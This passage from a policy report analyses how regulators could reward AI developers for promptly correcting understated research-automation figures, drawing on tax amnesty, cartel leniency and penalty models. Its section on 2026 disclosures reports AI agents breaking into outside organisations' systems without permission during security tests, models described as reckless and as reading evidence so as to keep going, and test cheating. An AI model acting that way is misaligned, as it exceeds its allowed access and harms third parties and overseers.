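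Larkfield would do the same if it reported 20% for the third quarter without correcting its earlier filings. A quiet correction helps the tax authority a good deal, since the authority can collect tax on the account from then on. An AI regulator would get a correct current figure but a misleading trend.

High penalties may have encouraged people to avoid the official programme. Langenmayr reports a median penalty of about $108,000 in the 2009 programme, compared with a median of about $16,000 in tax and interest. By 2017 the programme attracted just 600 applicants, and the IRS announced that it would close the following year, according to TaxConnections' *Tax Amnesty*. An AI regulator that imposes larger penalties for late corrections should expect some developers to put the right number in their next filing without disclosing the error. Requiring every filing to restate the previous four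 quarters would make that harder.

Unlike a standing credit, an amnesty lasts for a limited time, often a few months, so people who expect one have a reason to stop paying until it opens. *Strategic Tax Planning for State Tax Amnesties* tests for this in US states between 1982 and 2011 by comparing revenue in the quarters just before an amnesty with revenue a year earlier. States that excluded recent debts from the amnesty collected more in those quarters. This suggests that taxpayers in the other states were holding back taxes they already owed, although states that write stricter rules may also enforce them better.

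Other evidence is more reassuring. In *On the effects of repeated tax amnesties*, Sanchez Villalba studied the Argentine province of Tucumán, which used amnesties as a regular source of income. He expected them to reduce revenue in the long run but found no such effect. They brought in money sooner without raising the total. In a field experiment reported in *Toward an Understanding of Tax Amnesties*, Gil, Holz and colleagues (2023) found no sign that their intervention reduced later tax payments. Neither result should much reassure a regulator that needs its information on time, because a province can charge interest on late tax but a regulator can't recover what it loses from late information in that way. In *Tax Amnesties*, Le Borgne and Baer (2008) reviewed international experience for the International Monetary Fund and concluded that successful amnesties are the exception.

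A tax evader can keep a foreign account secret for decades, whereas dozens of Larkfield's employees may know about a re-rating, so the company has less control over when the news gets out. But Larkfield would keep whatever it gained from six months of less scrutiny, which makes waiting more attractive to it than to taxpayers, who usually repay everything they owe when they come forward, often with interest.

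### When cartels confess

Cartel members have a much stronger reason to hurry. In the European Union, the first company to report a price-fixing cartel can escape its fine entirely, while later applicants get only a discount.

*Delays in Leniency Application* (Gärtner and Zhou, 2012) examines the dates in 96 cartel cases that the European Commission decided between 1996 and 2012. More than three-quarters of the first leniency applications came after the cartel had already collapsed, and nearly 40% came at least a year after. More than half came after the Commission had raided the companies' offices, when it already knew the cartel existed.

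The rules allowed this, because a company that left a cartel could still claim full immunity until another member reported the cartel or the Commission found it. Reporting at once would have drawn attention to conduct that might never have come to light. Larkfield makes the same calculation, but a company that has left a cartel also risks a former partner confessing first.

A more certain reward may have shortened the delays. In 2002 the Commission made full immunity automatic for the first company to report, rather than discretionary. The average delay fell from 20 months to nine. In Gärtner and Zhou's simplest model, companies applied at about twice the earlier rate after the reform. But some other dates fitted the data slightly better than the reform date, and the paper does not conclude that the reform caused the change. The sample also excludes undiscovered cartels.

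More recent reports suggest that companies are competing harder to report first. *US, EU cartel enforcers seeing uptick in immunity applications* (Vasant and Hirst, 2024) quotes senior American and European officials who say that applications are rising and companies are losing out to faster rivals. Gärtner and Zhou warn that officials have a reason to exaggerate the pace, because fear of losing the race makes cartel members distrust each other. Even a close race doesn't show that companies reported promptly, since two companies may rush to report in the same week, five years after they stopped fixing prices.

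A developer that understates its own figure has no partner in the offence, so only its own staff can report it to the regulator first. If cartel members often waited a year even though a partner might report them, a developer that can claim credit at any time would probably wait at least as long. Rewards for employees who report false filings would put some of the same pressure on developers to come forward early.

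### Why late corrections are worth less here

Interest can make up for late tax, but nothing similar can make up for a number that officials needed nine months ago. If a developer had reported 8% in three quarterly filings over that time, officials might have decided not to hire inspectors, told legislators that a bill could wait, or let the company run its agents with fewer checks. Learning later that the figure was 20% would help them make the next decision but would not undo the effects of the earlier ones.

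Automation can also change a lot in nine months. A regulator that received one figure from Anthropic in March 2026 and the next in spring 2027 would not have known about the rise from 1% to 26% while it was happening.

Taking back the company's gain from a late correction, as EPA does with the economic benefit component of its penalties, would remove the reason to wait, but nobody can reliably estimate the dollar value of avoided scrutiny. The regulator therefore has to penalize delay without knowing how much the company gained from it.

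The penalty for delay should also not be so heavy that late companies never come forward. A figure corrected after nine months is still useful because it corrects the trend officials use for the following year.

### Deadlines and falling credits

The table shows how much each rule adds to Larkfield's expected penalty if it waits 30 days and then corrects the report. The penalty, the 75% credit and the 3% chance of detection are unchanged, and waiting still brings in $100,000.

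| Rule | Expected penalty added by waiting | Does waiting pay? |
|---|---|---|
| Credit available at any time | $22,500 | Yes |
| Credit available at any time, doubled penalty if the government finds the error | $52,500 | Yes |
| Extra $10,000 for each day of delay, with the credit applied to it | $104,250 | No |
| Credit falls ten points a month | $119,500 | No |
| Extra $10,000 for each day of delay, with no credit on it | $322,500 | No |
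| Credit ends today | $750,000 | No |

A deadline that runs from the discovery date looks strongest only under the table's assumption that Larkfield will correct. As with EPA's 21-day limit, a company that misses the deadline loses most of its reason to confess. A smaller credit for late corrections would help. Suppose Larkfield's gain has ended and the government could still find the error at any time in the next four years. Staying silent would then cost Larkfield an expected $768,000. It would correct if a 30% credit reduced what it owed to $700,000, but not if it owed the full $1 million.

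A regulator could avoid disputes about when a company discovered its error by measuring the delay from a date the regulator can observe. ESMT Berlin, a business school, describes a model in which firms are paid for prompt disclosure, and the payment shrinks each day after the last inspection. For automation figures, the equivalent would be a credit that shrinks from the day of the original filing. This would be easy to administer, but a company that found an honest mistake a year later and reported it the same day would unfairly get little credit, and other companies would have less reason to check old filings. Measuring from discovery is better if the law also requires companies to date and keep their internal estimates.

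A falling credit avoids the sudden loss of incentive at a deadline, but the regulator has to choose how fast it falls. Ten points a month is enough to deter delay by a company that gains $100,000 a month from waiting. If the gain is $200,000 a month, the credit has to fall by more than 18 points a month, and it disappears in just over four months. Since the regulator doesn't know the gain, it should make the credit fall quickly at first and then keep a small credit for companies that come forward very late.

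Both rules encourage hasty corrections. If each week of delay costs Larkfield money, it might submit a corrected figure of 20% after a quick look at the logs, then find that a careful re-rating gives 16%. Officials would then have three figures for the same quarter and good reason to doubt all of them. A short notice that names the filing, the figure and the likely direction of the error should therefore be enough to stop the credit from falling, provided the corrected number follows within a fixed time. The drawback is that cautious lawyers would send a notice about every figure that anyone had questioned.

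Companies may also send trivial corrections to be safe. If Larkfield reports every change of a tenth of a percentage point, its staff and the regulator's will spend time on errors that affect no decision. Companies could report most of these errors in quarterly lists like those BIS accepts, but they should still promptly report any that hide a change in the trend.

### Daily penalties

A daily penalty fixes the main weakness of a falling credit because it keeps growing after the credit has run out. At the $10,000 a day that the FRONTIER Act would charge for false registration details, a month's delay would add $300,000 to Larkfield's base penalty. The table shows that the rule would barely work if the regulator also applied the 75% credit to the daily penalty, so the credit should reduce only the base penalty.

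A daily charge can also discourage late corrections, because the amount a company owes for coming forward keeps growing. A developer that was a year late would owe $250,000 for the original error and $3.65 million for the delay, but nothing if it kept quiet and nobody found out. It might decide that it owed too much to come forward. Stopping the daily charge after 90 days would limit the total to $900,000 plus the base penalty, but the company could then wait longer without paying more.

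No cap avoids both problems. For quarterly figures, a cap of about 90 days seems reasonable, because by then the developer must submit another filing. If the developer knowingly repeats the wrong figure in that filing, the regulator can treat it as a new, deliberate violation with its own penalty.

The charge should start when the period for giving notice ends. If it started on the date of the original filing, a company that discovered an honest error nine months later would already owe about $2.7 million, and its lawyers would advise it to stop looking for errors.

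### Ending the credit when an audit is announced

Strategic late correction relies on claiming the credit at the last moment, so an obvious remedy is to withdraw the credit once the regulator announces an audit. This stops Larkfield from waiting for the audit letter, but it does much less to discourage delay if letters are rare. When a company has a 3% chance of receiving one each month, the risk of losing the credit costs it $22,500 a month, as before.

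Surprise audits don't always produce earlier corrections. *Time to Come Clean?* (Kim, 2015) models a firm that times its disclosures around inspections and finds that random inspections are not always better than inspections on a fixed schedule. *Relational enforcement* (Wagner and Knoepfle, 2021) also finds that regular inspections can work best when a regulator wants firms to disclose their own violations.

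Automation filings show why scheduled audits can help. If Larkfield knows that an audit in December has a 50% chance of finding the error, waiting past November adds $375,000 to its expected penalty, so it will correct in November. The timing is obvious, but the regulator gets the right figure. With rare surprise audits, Larkfield might keep the error in place for years. A yearly schedule still allows a delay of almost a year, so the regulator would have to audit quarterly or add some surprise checks between yearly audits.

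In Wagner and Knoepfle's model, the regulator suspends inspections of a firm during a violation the firm has self-reported. An AI regulator shouldn't copy that, because a developer could use a small correction to keep inspectors away from a larger error.

Withdrawing the credit once an audit begins also removes the reason to correct during the audit. The regulator may then have to spend weeks proving an error that the company would have admitted for a modest discount. A small credit for corrections made in the first few days of an audit would avoid that work, but if it is too large, companies will wait for the audit notice before correcting. If the chance of an audit is 3% a month, the difference between the ordinary credit and the audit credit gives companies little reason to correct sooner, so that incentive has to come mainly from the falling credit or the daily penalty.

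### Limits on repeat use

A company that corrects late once may have been disorganised, but one that does so every year is probably planning to rely on the credit. The regulator could halve the credit for a second late correction within three years and refuse it for a third.

If such a limit counted every correction, it would penalise developers that keep improving their measurements, like EPA's repeat bar. It would also encourage companies to save their credit for the error most likely to come out. Suppose Larkfield finds a two-point error in spring and suspects a ten-point error in another filing. If it can earn credit only once, it may keep quiet about the smaller error in case it needs the credit for the larger one. Counting only corrections that miss the notice deadline largely avoids both problems, because companies that report promptly keep their full credit however often they use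 it.

### One-time opening windows

A regulator could instead offer generous terms for a short period and then withdraw them. Suppose the low figure will be worth $100,000 a month to Larkfield for six more months, and the government could find the error at any time in the next five years. With a standing credit, Larkfield would wait six months and then correct, gaining about $557,000 on average and paying about $375,000. If the credit ends today for good, Larkfield can pay $250,000 now or keep quiet. Keeping quiet brings the same gain but an expected penalty of $839,000, for a net loss of about $282,000, so Larkfield does better by correcting today.

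*Dynamic Amnesty Programs* (Kapon 2022) analyzes the general case. In its model, new offenders keep arriving, and their gains start high and later fall. A standing offer of amnesty lets them profit while the gain is high and report once it drops. A single amnesty window gets offenders with high gains to report but misses everyone who arrives afterwards. The best policy combines the two by repeating a cycle: the penalty for coming forward gradually falls to its minimum, then jumps back up. If gains never change, a constant penalty is best.

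The cycle seems to contradict the case for a credit that falls over time, but Kapon's regulator sets one penalty for everybody on a given date and can't treat a recent offender differently from someone who broke the law years ago. An AI regulator with dated internal records can start a separate countdown for each error, so it has less need of a cycle.

Kapon's model also leaves out the main danger of repeated windows, which is that a developer may choose to file a low figure because it expects another window. The offenders in his model don't choose whether to break the law, and they can stop only by reporting, whereas a developer can stop quietly by putting the right number in its next filing. Evidence from American states suggests that people do plan around amnesties when recent debts qualify.

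A single penalty-free correction window makes sense when a reporting law is new, because developers will have measured automation badly in their first filings and many will want to correct honest errors. The regulator could give them 60 days to do so, and exclude any filing made after it announced the window so that nobody could file a low figure to take advantage. The window would also forgive some deliberate understatements. The regulator would have to refuse the next request for a window, because developers who expect another one have a reason to delay their corrections until it opens.

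## What a correction costs an AI developer besides the fine

The comparisons so far have mostly left out what a developer could lose by coming forward, other than the fine. Once officials learn that AI does 20% of Larkfield's research instead of 8%, they may inspect the company more often, other authorities may open cases against it, and rivals may find out how far ahead it is. These losses could be far larger than the fine, and a discount on the fine would not reduce them.

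### Adding the other losses

Call the total of these losses K, and assume for now that Larkfield loses the same amount whether it corrects the figure or the government finds the error. In the earlier notation, correcting is cheaper when:

(1 − c)F + K < p[(1 + a)F + K]

Larkfield is certain to lose K, the cost besides the fine, if it corrects its report, but if it stays silent it loses K only if the error is detected, which has probability p. Suppose the fine is $1 million, K is $50 million and p is 20%. Correcting the report then costs $50 million even if the government waives the whole fine, while staying silent costs 0.2 × ($1 million + $50 million) = $10.2 million on average.

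The table repeats the calculation for other values of K. All the values are illustrative, because K is very hard to measure for a real developer.

| K (illustrative) | Correcting, full fine | Correcting, fine waived | Silence, on average | Does the waiver change the cheaper choice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain of $2 million | Gain of $1 million | Gain of $2 million | Gain of $200,000 | No, correcting is cheaper anyway |
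| $0 | $1 million | $0 | $200,000 | Yes |
| $100,000 | $1.1 million | $100,000 | $220,000 | Yes |
| $1 million | $2 million | $1 million | $400,000 | No, silence is cheaper anyway |
| $50 million | $51 million | $50 million | $10.2 million | No, silence is cheaper anyway |

With these numbers, waiving the fine matters only if K lies between a gain of $1 million and a loss of $250,000. K is a gain if the truth helps Larkfield, for instance by impressing customers. Doubling the penalty for silence raises the upper limit to a loss of $500,000, and quadrupling the penalty raises it to $1 million.

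When the fine was the only cost, its size didn't affect whether correcting was cheaper than staying silent. Including the other costs of a correction, K, makes the size of the fine matter, because K doesn't grow with the fine. With K at $50 million and a full waiver, correcting is cheaper only if the fine exceeds $200 million or the chance of detection exceeds 98%.

K should include only the losses that the correction itself causes. If Larkfield plans to report the true 20% next quarter, officials will soon watch it more closely whether or not it corrects its old filings, so correcting them adds only the losses from admitting they were wrong. K is much larger for a company that plans to keep reporting 8%.

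### What might follow a correction

Closer oversight is the most predictable burden of a correction. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats, who won both houses of Congress that month, plan to investigate how AI companies disclose safety incidents. It also cites a Politico report that Representative Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act to add disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help build their successors. If duties like these began at a set level of automation, Larkfield could become subject to them by correcting its figure from 8% to 20%.

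A corrected figure could also push a company past one of its own safety thresholds. Anthropic considers self-improvement a possible concern once AI progress is twice as fast as it was before AI assistance. According to SiliconANGLE, the company reported that it had not reached that point but was less confident of this than before. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, test scores no longer gave the company an easy way to rule out the need for a stricter safety standard for automated research, so it relied mainly on staff impressions and an employee survey. A mistake in a survey like that could change which safeguards a model needs.

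The developer also has to pay to find out what else went wrong. OpenAI has been searching about 50 petabytes of data for incidents in which its agents misbehaved. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* puts the cost at more than $500,000 a day, so two days of searching cost more than California's maximum fine for one violation. Re-rating research tasks should be far cheaper, unless a regulator responds to one wrong figure by asking the developer to rebuild every past filing.

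Investor suits are harder to predict. *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO* (Stan, 2026) reported that both companies filed to sell shares to the public around June 2026. Tom's Hardware noted that Anthropic published unaudited automation figures within days of its filing. An investor who paid too much because a company overstated its automation would have a more obvious complaint than one misled by an understatement. But a correction could reveal that the company had told investors one thing and the government another.

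CNA lists other American authorities that might investigate. The Federal Trade Commission can pursue a company for concealing known dangers, and the Justice Department can use ordinary fraud and securities laws. A correction would give either agency a written admission to start from.

Finally, the developer may lose ground to rivals. Charnock and colleagues warn that competitors may speed up their own automation if a developer publicly reveals a large shift of computing power towards internal use. Larkfield would then lose some of its lead, and the government would face the faster race it was collecting the figures to detect.

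### Fines beside revenue

California's $1 million maximum fine is 0.2% of revenue for a company at the law's $500 million threshold. Reuters' *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026) puts Anthropic's annualised revenue at more than $65 billion at the end of July, and Axios' *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (2026) puts OpenAI's at nearly $70 billion. Both reports rely on unnamed sources. If they are roughly right, each company takes in $1 million about every eight minutes. The $3 million maximum for repeat violations in New York and Illinois is less than half an hour's revenue for either company.

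A penalty for each day of violation could grow large enough to matter. At the FRONTIER Act's $1 million a day, it would reach the $200 million that Larkfield's example requires in 200 days, assuming the penalty covered inaccurate summaries at all.

The European Union's maximum fine is much larger, at 3% of worldwide turnover, or $1.95 billion for a company with $65 billion in revenue. If K, the cost besides the fine, is $50 million and the chance of detection is 20%, silence would cost $400 million on average, and correcting would be cheaper with any credit above about 82%. The fine is then so much larger than K that whether correcting is cheaper again depends mainly on the size of the credit. Actual fines would usually be well below the maximum, though, and this one applies to wrong answers to a European Commission request, so it might not cover an ordinary report.

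### Reasons to come forward without a discount

So far K has been the same whether a company corrects or gets caught. That is probably wrong, because customers, staff and officials tend to forgive an admission more easily than a cover-up. Suppose correcting costs Larkfield $50 million in losses besides the fine, and its chance of detection is 20%. With no discount on the fine, it should correct if getting caught would cost it more than $254 million in such losses. With a full waiver, the threshold is $249 million. The discount hardly changes the threshold, so on this view the decision depends almost entirely on reputation.

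Staff can make exposure more likely. *'Gambling with our lives'* (Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman, 2026) reports that an Anthropic researcher quit in September 2026, warning that people building AI believe it could kill everyone, and that a senior colleague publicly agreed. That dispute wasn't about a filing, but people willing to give up a job over safety might also be willing to report their employer for filing a false number. If staff raised Larkfield's chance of exposure to 50%, the company should correct even without a discount when getting caught would cost more than $101 million, about twice the cost of correcting.

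Candour can also earn some goodwill. Zvi was at first sceptical of Anthropic's risk reports but came to welcome them because they contained alarming information that the company did not have to disclose (*Anthropic Risk Report*, 2026). Anthropic also chose to publish its 26% automation figure and presented it as a reason for more scrutiny (Scripps News, *AI is now building its own successor*). A high figure therefore doesn't always hurt a developer, though it is still easier for a developer to announce one at a time of its choosing than to admit that it gave the government a lower one.

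Charnock and colleagues argue that developers have only weak incentives to mislead, because published safety frameworks leave a written record that regulators can later use against them. I find this too optimistic for automation figures. A written record deters a company only if somebody eventually compares it with the logs, which stay inside the company.

### How developers disclosed incidents in 2026

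Disclosures from 2026 give some idea of how strong these pressures are. Several developers revealed that their AI models had entered outside organisations' computers without permission. None was correcting a filing, and no law offered them a smaller fine in return.

| Developer | What happened | When the developer learned of it | Whom it told, and when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Three break-ins during security tests, the earliest in April | July 24 | Affected organisations from July 27, the public on July 30 |
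| OpenAI | An agent entered an Australian Medicare statistics portal in June | By August 12 | The agency that runs Medicare on September 10 |
| Google | Gemini entered three companies' systems in May | Late July | The companies and federal authorities (dates unclear), the public in September |

On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company began checking its own tests two days later and published its findings within a week. By then it had reached two of the three affected organisations, and neither had noticed a break-in.

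OpenAI's news prompted Anthropic to search, but the disclosure itself was largely unprompted, because no victim seemed about to expose what Anthropic had found. The findings might have come out soon anyway. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reports that Irregular, the company that ran the tests, told all the affected AI developers about the problem in late July. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the UK AI Security Institute reported another incident on August 4, from its own tests of an Anthropic model.

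OpenAI was slower to tell Australia. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* gives a timeline from documents tabled in parliament. OpenAI's security team had recorded the intrusion by August 12, but the company didn't email an inbox for public security tips until at least 29 days later. Agency staff first saw the email the following afternoon, and the prime minister's office heard nine days after OpenAI sent it. Under a deadline like EPA's 21 days, OpenAI would have been too late for a discount.

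Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an Australian inquiry that the company had wanted to understand the facts first. He also agreed that the intrusion "might not have been discovered" without the email. OpenAI therefore disclosed an intrusion that was unlikely to be detected, which is evidence that companies don't report only what others are about to find. However, its wider review came after the Hugging Face attack was exposed.

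After the disclosure, Australia set up a task force and began to consider whether the intrusion broke the law. A Senate inquiry called the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic to appear, and policy experts expected tougher legislation, according to Khaleej Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs called to appear at Australian AI probe* (2026). Some of the anger was about the delay in disclosing, which deeply disappointed the prime minister, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). K may therefore be smaller for a developer that reports promptly, although nobody can separate the effects of the delay from those of the intrusion.

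OpenAI concluded that it should report sooner, even with partial information. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that the company told the state of New South Wales about a later intrusion within 48 hours. Another developer could conclude from the same events that it is better to send no email.

Google had decided not to announce its incidents. The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026) reports that Google saw no need for public disclosure. Gulf News' *Google Gemini breached three companies during cybersecurity test* reports that Google confirmed the incidents only after questions from The Wall Street Journal, and argued that Gemini had done no damage and had stopped once it recognised real companies. The public announcement was clearly prompted, but Google said it had already informed the companies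 and federal authorities. Under a rule on filings, the relevant date would be when the authorities heard, which may have been well before the newspaper called.

These cases support the view that developers will sometimes come forward without a discount. They can't show how often, because incidents that developers kept secret don't appear in the record. The pressure to come forward is also likely to be weaker for automation figures, because an inaccurate figure, unlike a break-in, has no victim who may notice it and complain.

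### Corrections to published documents

Developers do correct their own documents, mostly when the change matters little. The Opus 4.6 system card opens with a list of dated corrections. Anthropic lowered one test score from 70.7% to 70.6%, and lowered others by up to about a quarter of a point after better software detected more cases of cheating. It also changed a quoted promise about "all future models" to "all future frontier models", to match the wording of the original commitment. Corrections this small do a developer almost no harm, so they are weak evidence of what a company would do about a 12-point error.

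A more serious correction came in August 2026. Anthropic's February risk report had rated the risk from its models as very low, but had overlooked the platforms where contractors give feedback on them. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company now rates the February risk as low. This is a correction because it replaces an old conclusion and gives the reason. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that in the same month Anthropic also raised its current rating for misaligned models from very low to low because of recent cybersecurity incidents. That update reflected new events and didn't mean the old rating had been wrong.

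Anthropic has also corrected its July account of the break-ins. It had called them closer to operational failures than to misbehaviour by its models, partly because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. In a later assessment, it concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on. It also reported a fourth incident, from January, which its first search had missed. Staff found it in August while preparing transcripts for an outside review by METR. The company said it had limited its early analysis to disclose quickly. Some early notices will be wrong in this way, and a regulator that wants them should not punish developers for correcting them.

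No developer appears to have publicly withdrawn an automation percentage and replaced it with a higher one. The closest case involves a single survey answer. METR (2026) reviewed the section of Anthropic's February risk report on automated research and found that the company had counted one missing answer as a negative one. If a negative answer meant that the model couldn't do the work, the mistake understated automation. In a survey of 20 people, one answer would move the result by five percentage points. *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* accounts for changes that METR expected Anthropic to make. Even if Anthropic made them all, the case is weak evidence of whether a developer would report a mistake that only its own staff knew about, because an outside reviewer found this one.

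### Making a correction less costly

If K keeps developers silent, a regulator can try to lower it, most simply by letting them make corrections in confidence. Charnock and colleagues recommend giving sensitive details to regulators or trusted outsiders while publishing only a summary. Anthropic did something similar when it showed METR an unredacted version of one risk report before METR wrote its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026). Confidentiality keeps the corrected figure from rivals, but as Charnock and colleagues concede, it can't stop the regulator from disliking what it reads.

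A law could also bar other authorities and private claimants from using a correction as evidence against the company. This differs from the audit privileges that EPA opposes, because the regulator still gets the information. The protection should cover the correction but not the records behind it, or Larkfield could keep the executive's most damaging emails out of court by attaching them. The protection also shouldn't cover individuals who knowingly filed a false figure.

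Suppose Larkfield's illustrative $50 million consists of $20 million from rivals learning of its lead, $20 million from investors and other authorities, and $10 million from closer oversight. At best, confidentiality removes the first $20 million and protection from use elsewhere removes the second. If the regulator publishes the case whenever it catches a company that stayed silent, the comparison becomes:

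| Terms for a company that corrects | Other losses | Total with the fine waived | Total with a 75% credit | Silence, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public correction, no protection | $50 million | $50 million | $50.25 million | $10.2 million |
| Confidential correction | $30 million | $30 million | $30.25 million | $10.2 million |
| Confidential and protected from use elsewhere | $10 million | $10 million | $10.25 million | $10.2 million |

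In the last row, Larkfield's decision again depends on the discount. It would correct with a full waiver but not with a 75% credit. The margin is thin and the numbers are invented, but the example shows why the regulator should treat a company that corrects its own report differently from one it catches. If it kept both kinds of case confidential, companies would have less to lose by staying silent as well as by correcting.

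Credit also needs to cover every authority that can fine the company for the same error. Suppose future rules led Larkfield to file the same wrong figure in California, New York and Illinois. Each state's penalty is $1 million, and discovery by one state would lead to penalties in all three. With K at zero and a 20% chance of detection, staying silent costs $600,000 on average. Correcting the figure costs $2 million if only California waives its penalty, but $300,000 if all three states waive 90% of theirs.

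The states could agree to treat a correction sent to one of them as sent to all of them on the same day, and federal prosecutors would need to join the agreement too. Foreign governments would be harder to include, and a developer that operates worldwide may answer to many of them. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations around the world about incidents involving its agents.

### What the public would lose

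The main objection to keeping corrections confidential is that the public has an interest in knowing about them. If automated research could speed up AI as much as AI developers warn, voters and legislators need to know how much of it is happening, and a confidential correction leaves them relying on the inaccurate report. Officials may also prefer secrecy for their own reasons. In the Australian case, a senior agency official planned to ask OpenAI to agree that neither side would publish anything without the other's consent. Australians learned of the intrusion two weeks after OpenAI's email and more than three months after it happened.

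Part of K, the closer oversight that follows a correction, is an intended effect of the law. If a government promised to ignore corrections, the reported figures would be useless. A government has much less reason to want rivals to learn Larkfield's research plans, or to want three authorities to punish the same mistake separately. A regulator should try to reduce those losses and leave the closer oversight in place.

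Charnock and colleagues note that pressure to publish can discourage companies from examining their own practices, because they would have to reveal whatever they found. The public might then learn less than it would under a confidential rule. This is plausible, but a company could use the same argument to resist almost any disclosure.

Publishing only industry totals would not reliably hide which developer made a correction, because there are so few developers. If three developers of equal size reported and Larkfield corrected its figure from 8% to 20%, the industry average would rise by four points. Each rival would know that the change came from one of the other two developers. If there were only two developers, the rival could subtract its own figure from the total to get Larkfield's exactly.

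Delaying publication is a better compromise. Charnock and colleagues suggest giving some sensitive details to regulators first and publishing them a little later, and developers could do the same with corrected figures. Rivals would learn that Larkfield had been ahead some months ago, which is less useful to them than knowing where it is now. But even a three-month delay could keep the true figure from the public until after a vote on automated research, so legislators would need a confidential briefing before the vote.

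## Drafting and applying a correction rule for research-automation reports

No government has written a rule for correcting automation figures. The rule below was drafted for this report and borrows from the older schemes where they suit a quarterly figure. It assumes a law like Larkfield's, under which large developers file the share of research tasks that AI systems complete with only high-level human supervision. The deadlines and amounts are starting points, because nobody has tried them on AI developers.

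The rule needs a maximum penalty of $3 million per violation. New York and Illinois allow that only for repeat violations, and California's limit is $1 million, so legislators in all three states would have to change the law.

### What counts as an error

> A developer files its measurement method with its first figure. A figure is wrong if the filed method, applied to the best records now available, gives a different result. The error is material if the two differ by at least two percentage points or a quarter of the filed figure, whichever is smaller. It is also material if it hides a change in the trend or was deliberate.

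A designer could instead require the whole industry to use one method. Chan, Winter and colleagues want standardised reporting, which would let officials compare companies, but no agreed standard exists yet.

Illinois and California ban "materially false or misleading" statements without giving a number. That wording works better in unusual cases, but each company has to judge whether its own error is big enough to report. A numerical threshold settles most cases in advance. A threshold of two percentage points alone would be too lax for a company with little automation. If the company filed 1% and the true share was 2.5%, the error would be below the threshold, and the government would miss more than half of the automated work. The other test, a quarter of the figure, also equals two points when the figure is 8%.

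The comparison must use the same sample of tasks both times. With a sample of 1,000 tasks, a figure of 40% can move by about three points just because a different sample includes more automated work, and honest companies shouldn't have to file corrections for chance variation. Smaller errors go on a list attached to the next filing, like the one the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) accepts for minor violations.

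### A duty to correct, with credit for doing so

> A developer must correct every material error, whether the figure was too low or too high. A correction can earn credit even though the law requires it. Every six months, a second team must re-rate 200 randomly chosen tasks and send the regulator the result.

Illinois already has a duty of this kind for one minor document. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the final form of Senate Bill 315, a developer can owe $1,000 for each day it fails to correct false information in its ownership statement. Like California's law, the Act lets a developer amend a safety incident report but doesn't require it to. Neither provision covers the summaries on internal use.

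Offering a credit without a duty to correct would be simpler, but it would give developers no reason to correct figures that the good-faith exception already protects. Requiring corrections without a credit works for greenhouse gas reports, which follow a set formula. With automation figures, however, a careless developer that corrected its report would owe the full penalty, while one that kept quiet would probably owe nothing.

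Combining the two raises the Justice Department's problem, since a correction that the law requires may not count as voluntary. The rule avoids this by treating the wrong filing and the later silence as separate violations. The credit reduces the penalty for the wrong filing, and nobody earns credit for avoiding the penalty for silence. Errors found through the required re-rating earn the same credit as any others, because otherwise the second team would have a reason to search less thoroughly.

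### The discovery date

> Each developer names a reporting officer. The discovery date is the day the officer receives evidence that would lead a reasonable person to think a figure may be materially wrong. If anyone else who measures, checks or approves the figure receives the evidence, the discovery date is no later than ten days after they receive it. The knowledge of anyone who helped hide the error does not count.

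EPA starts its deadline when any employee has good evidence, which is harder to evade. But at an AI developer, hundreds of engineers may have seen a log that contradicts the figure when read the right way. Starting the deadline when the board has the evidence would be clearer, although it would reward managers for keeping bad news from directors. Ten days give staff time to pass the evidence on, and the company gains nothing by stopping them.

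The Illinois Act gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident after "learning facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one has occurred. The same standard would work for errors in reported figures, but 72 hours would be too short. An injury from an accident is usually obvious, whereas two competent teams can argue for weeks about whether AI led a task.

Without the last sentence of the clause, Larkfield would be late almost from the day its executive lied, and the board would have little reason to report the lie. But the sentence creates a loophole, because a company could move the date by blaming a manager who merely failed to act. The company should have to name the person and show what they did.

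### Setting the credit

The base penalty is $1 million, which covers all filings made wrong by the same cause. A developer that sends notice within 14 days of discovering the error gets a credit of 100% if the error was honest, 80% if it was careless and 50% if it was deliberate. After that, the credit falls by one percentage point a day until it reaches half its original value. The developer must send the corrected figure within 45 days of discovery and an explanation within 90. Knowingly repeating the wrong figure is a new, deliberate violation. The credit is no longer available once the regulator sends a letter naming the filing, unless the 14 days are still running. The penalty triples if the regulator finds the error before the developer reports it and the error was deliberate, had been known to the developer for more than 14 days, or would probably have been caught by a check that was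 skipped. A developer that admits such an error within ten days of the letter gets 10% off.

Honest errors are clerical mistakes and figures that were reasonable given the evidence available at the time. They carry no penalty unless the developer does not correct them.

| What happened | Honest | Careless | Deliberate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer gives notice within 14 days | $0 | $200,000 | $500,000 |
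| Developer gives notice much later, before any letter | $500,000 | $600,000 | $750,000 |
| Regulator finds the error before the discovery date | $0 | $1 million | $3 million |
| Regulator finds it after the developer knew and missed the 14 days | $3 million | $3 million | $3 million |

If the chance of detection is 20%, staying silent about an error costs a developer $600,000 on average, which is more than prompt notice costs for either a careless or a deliberate error. Prompt notice remains cheaper as long as the chance of detection is above about 7% for a careless error and about 17% for a deliberate one. A single rate for every kind of error would avoid arguments about intent, but it would either charge companies for typing mistakes or penalize lying too lightly.

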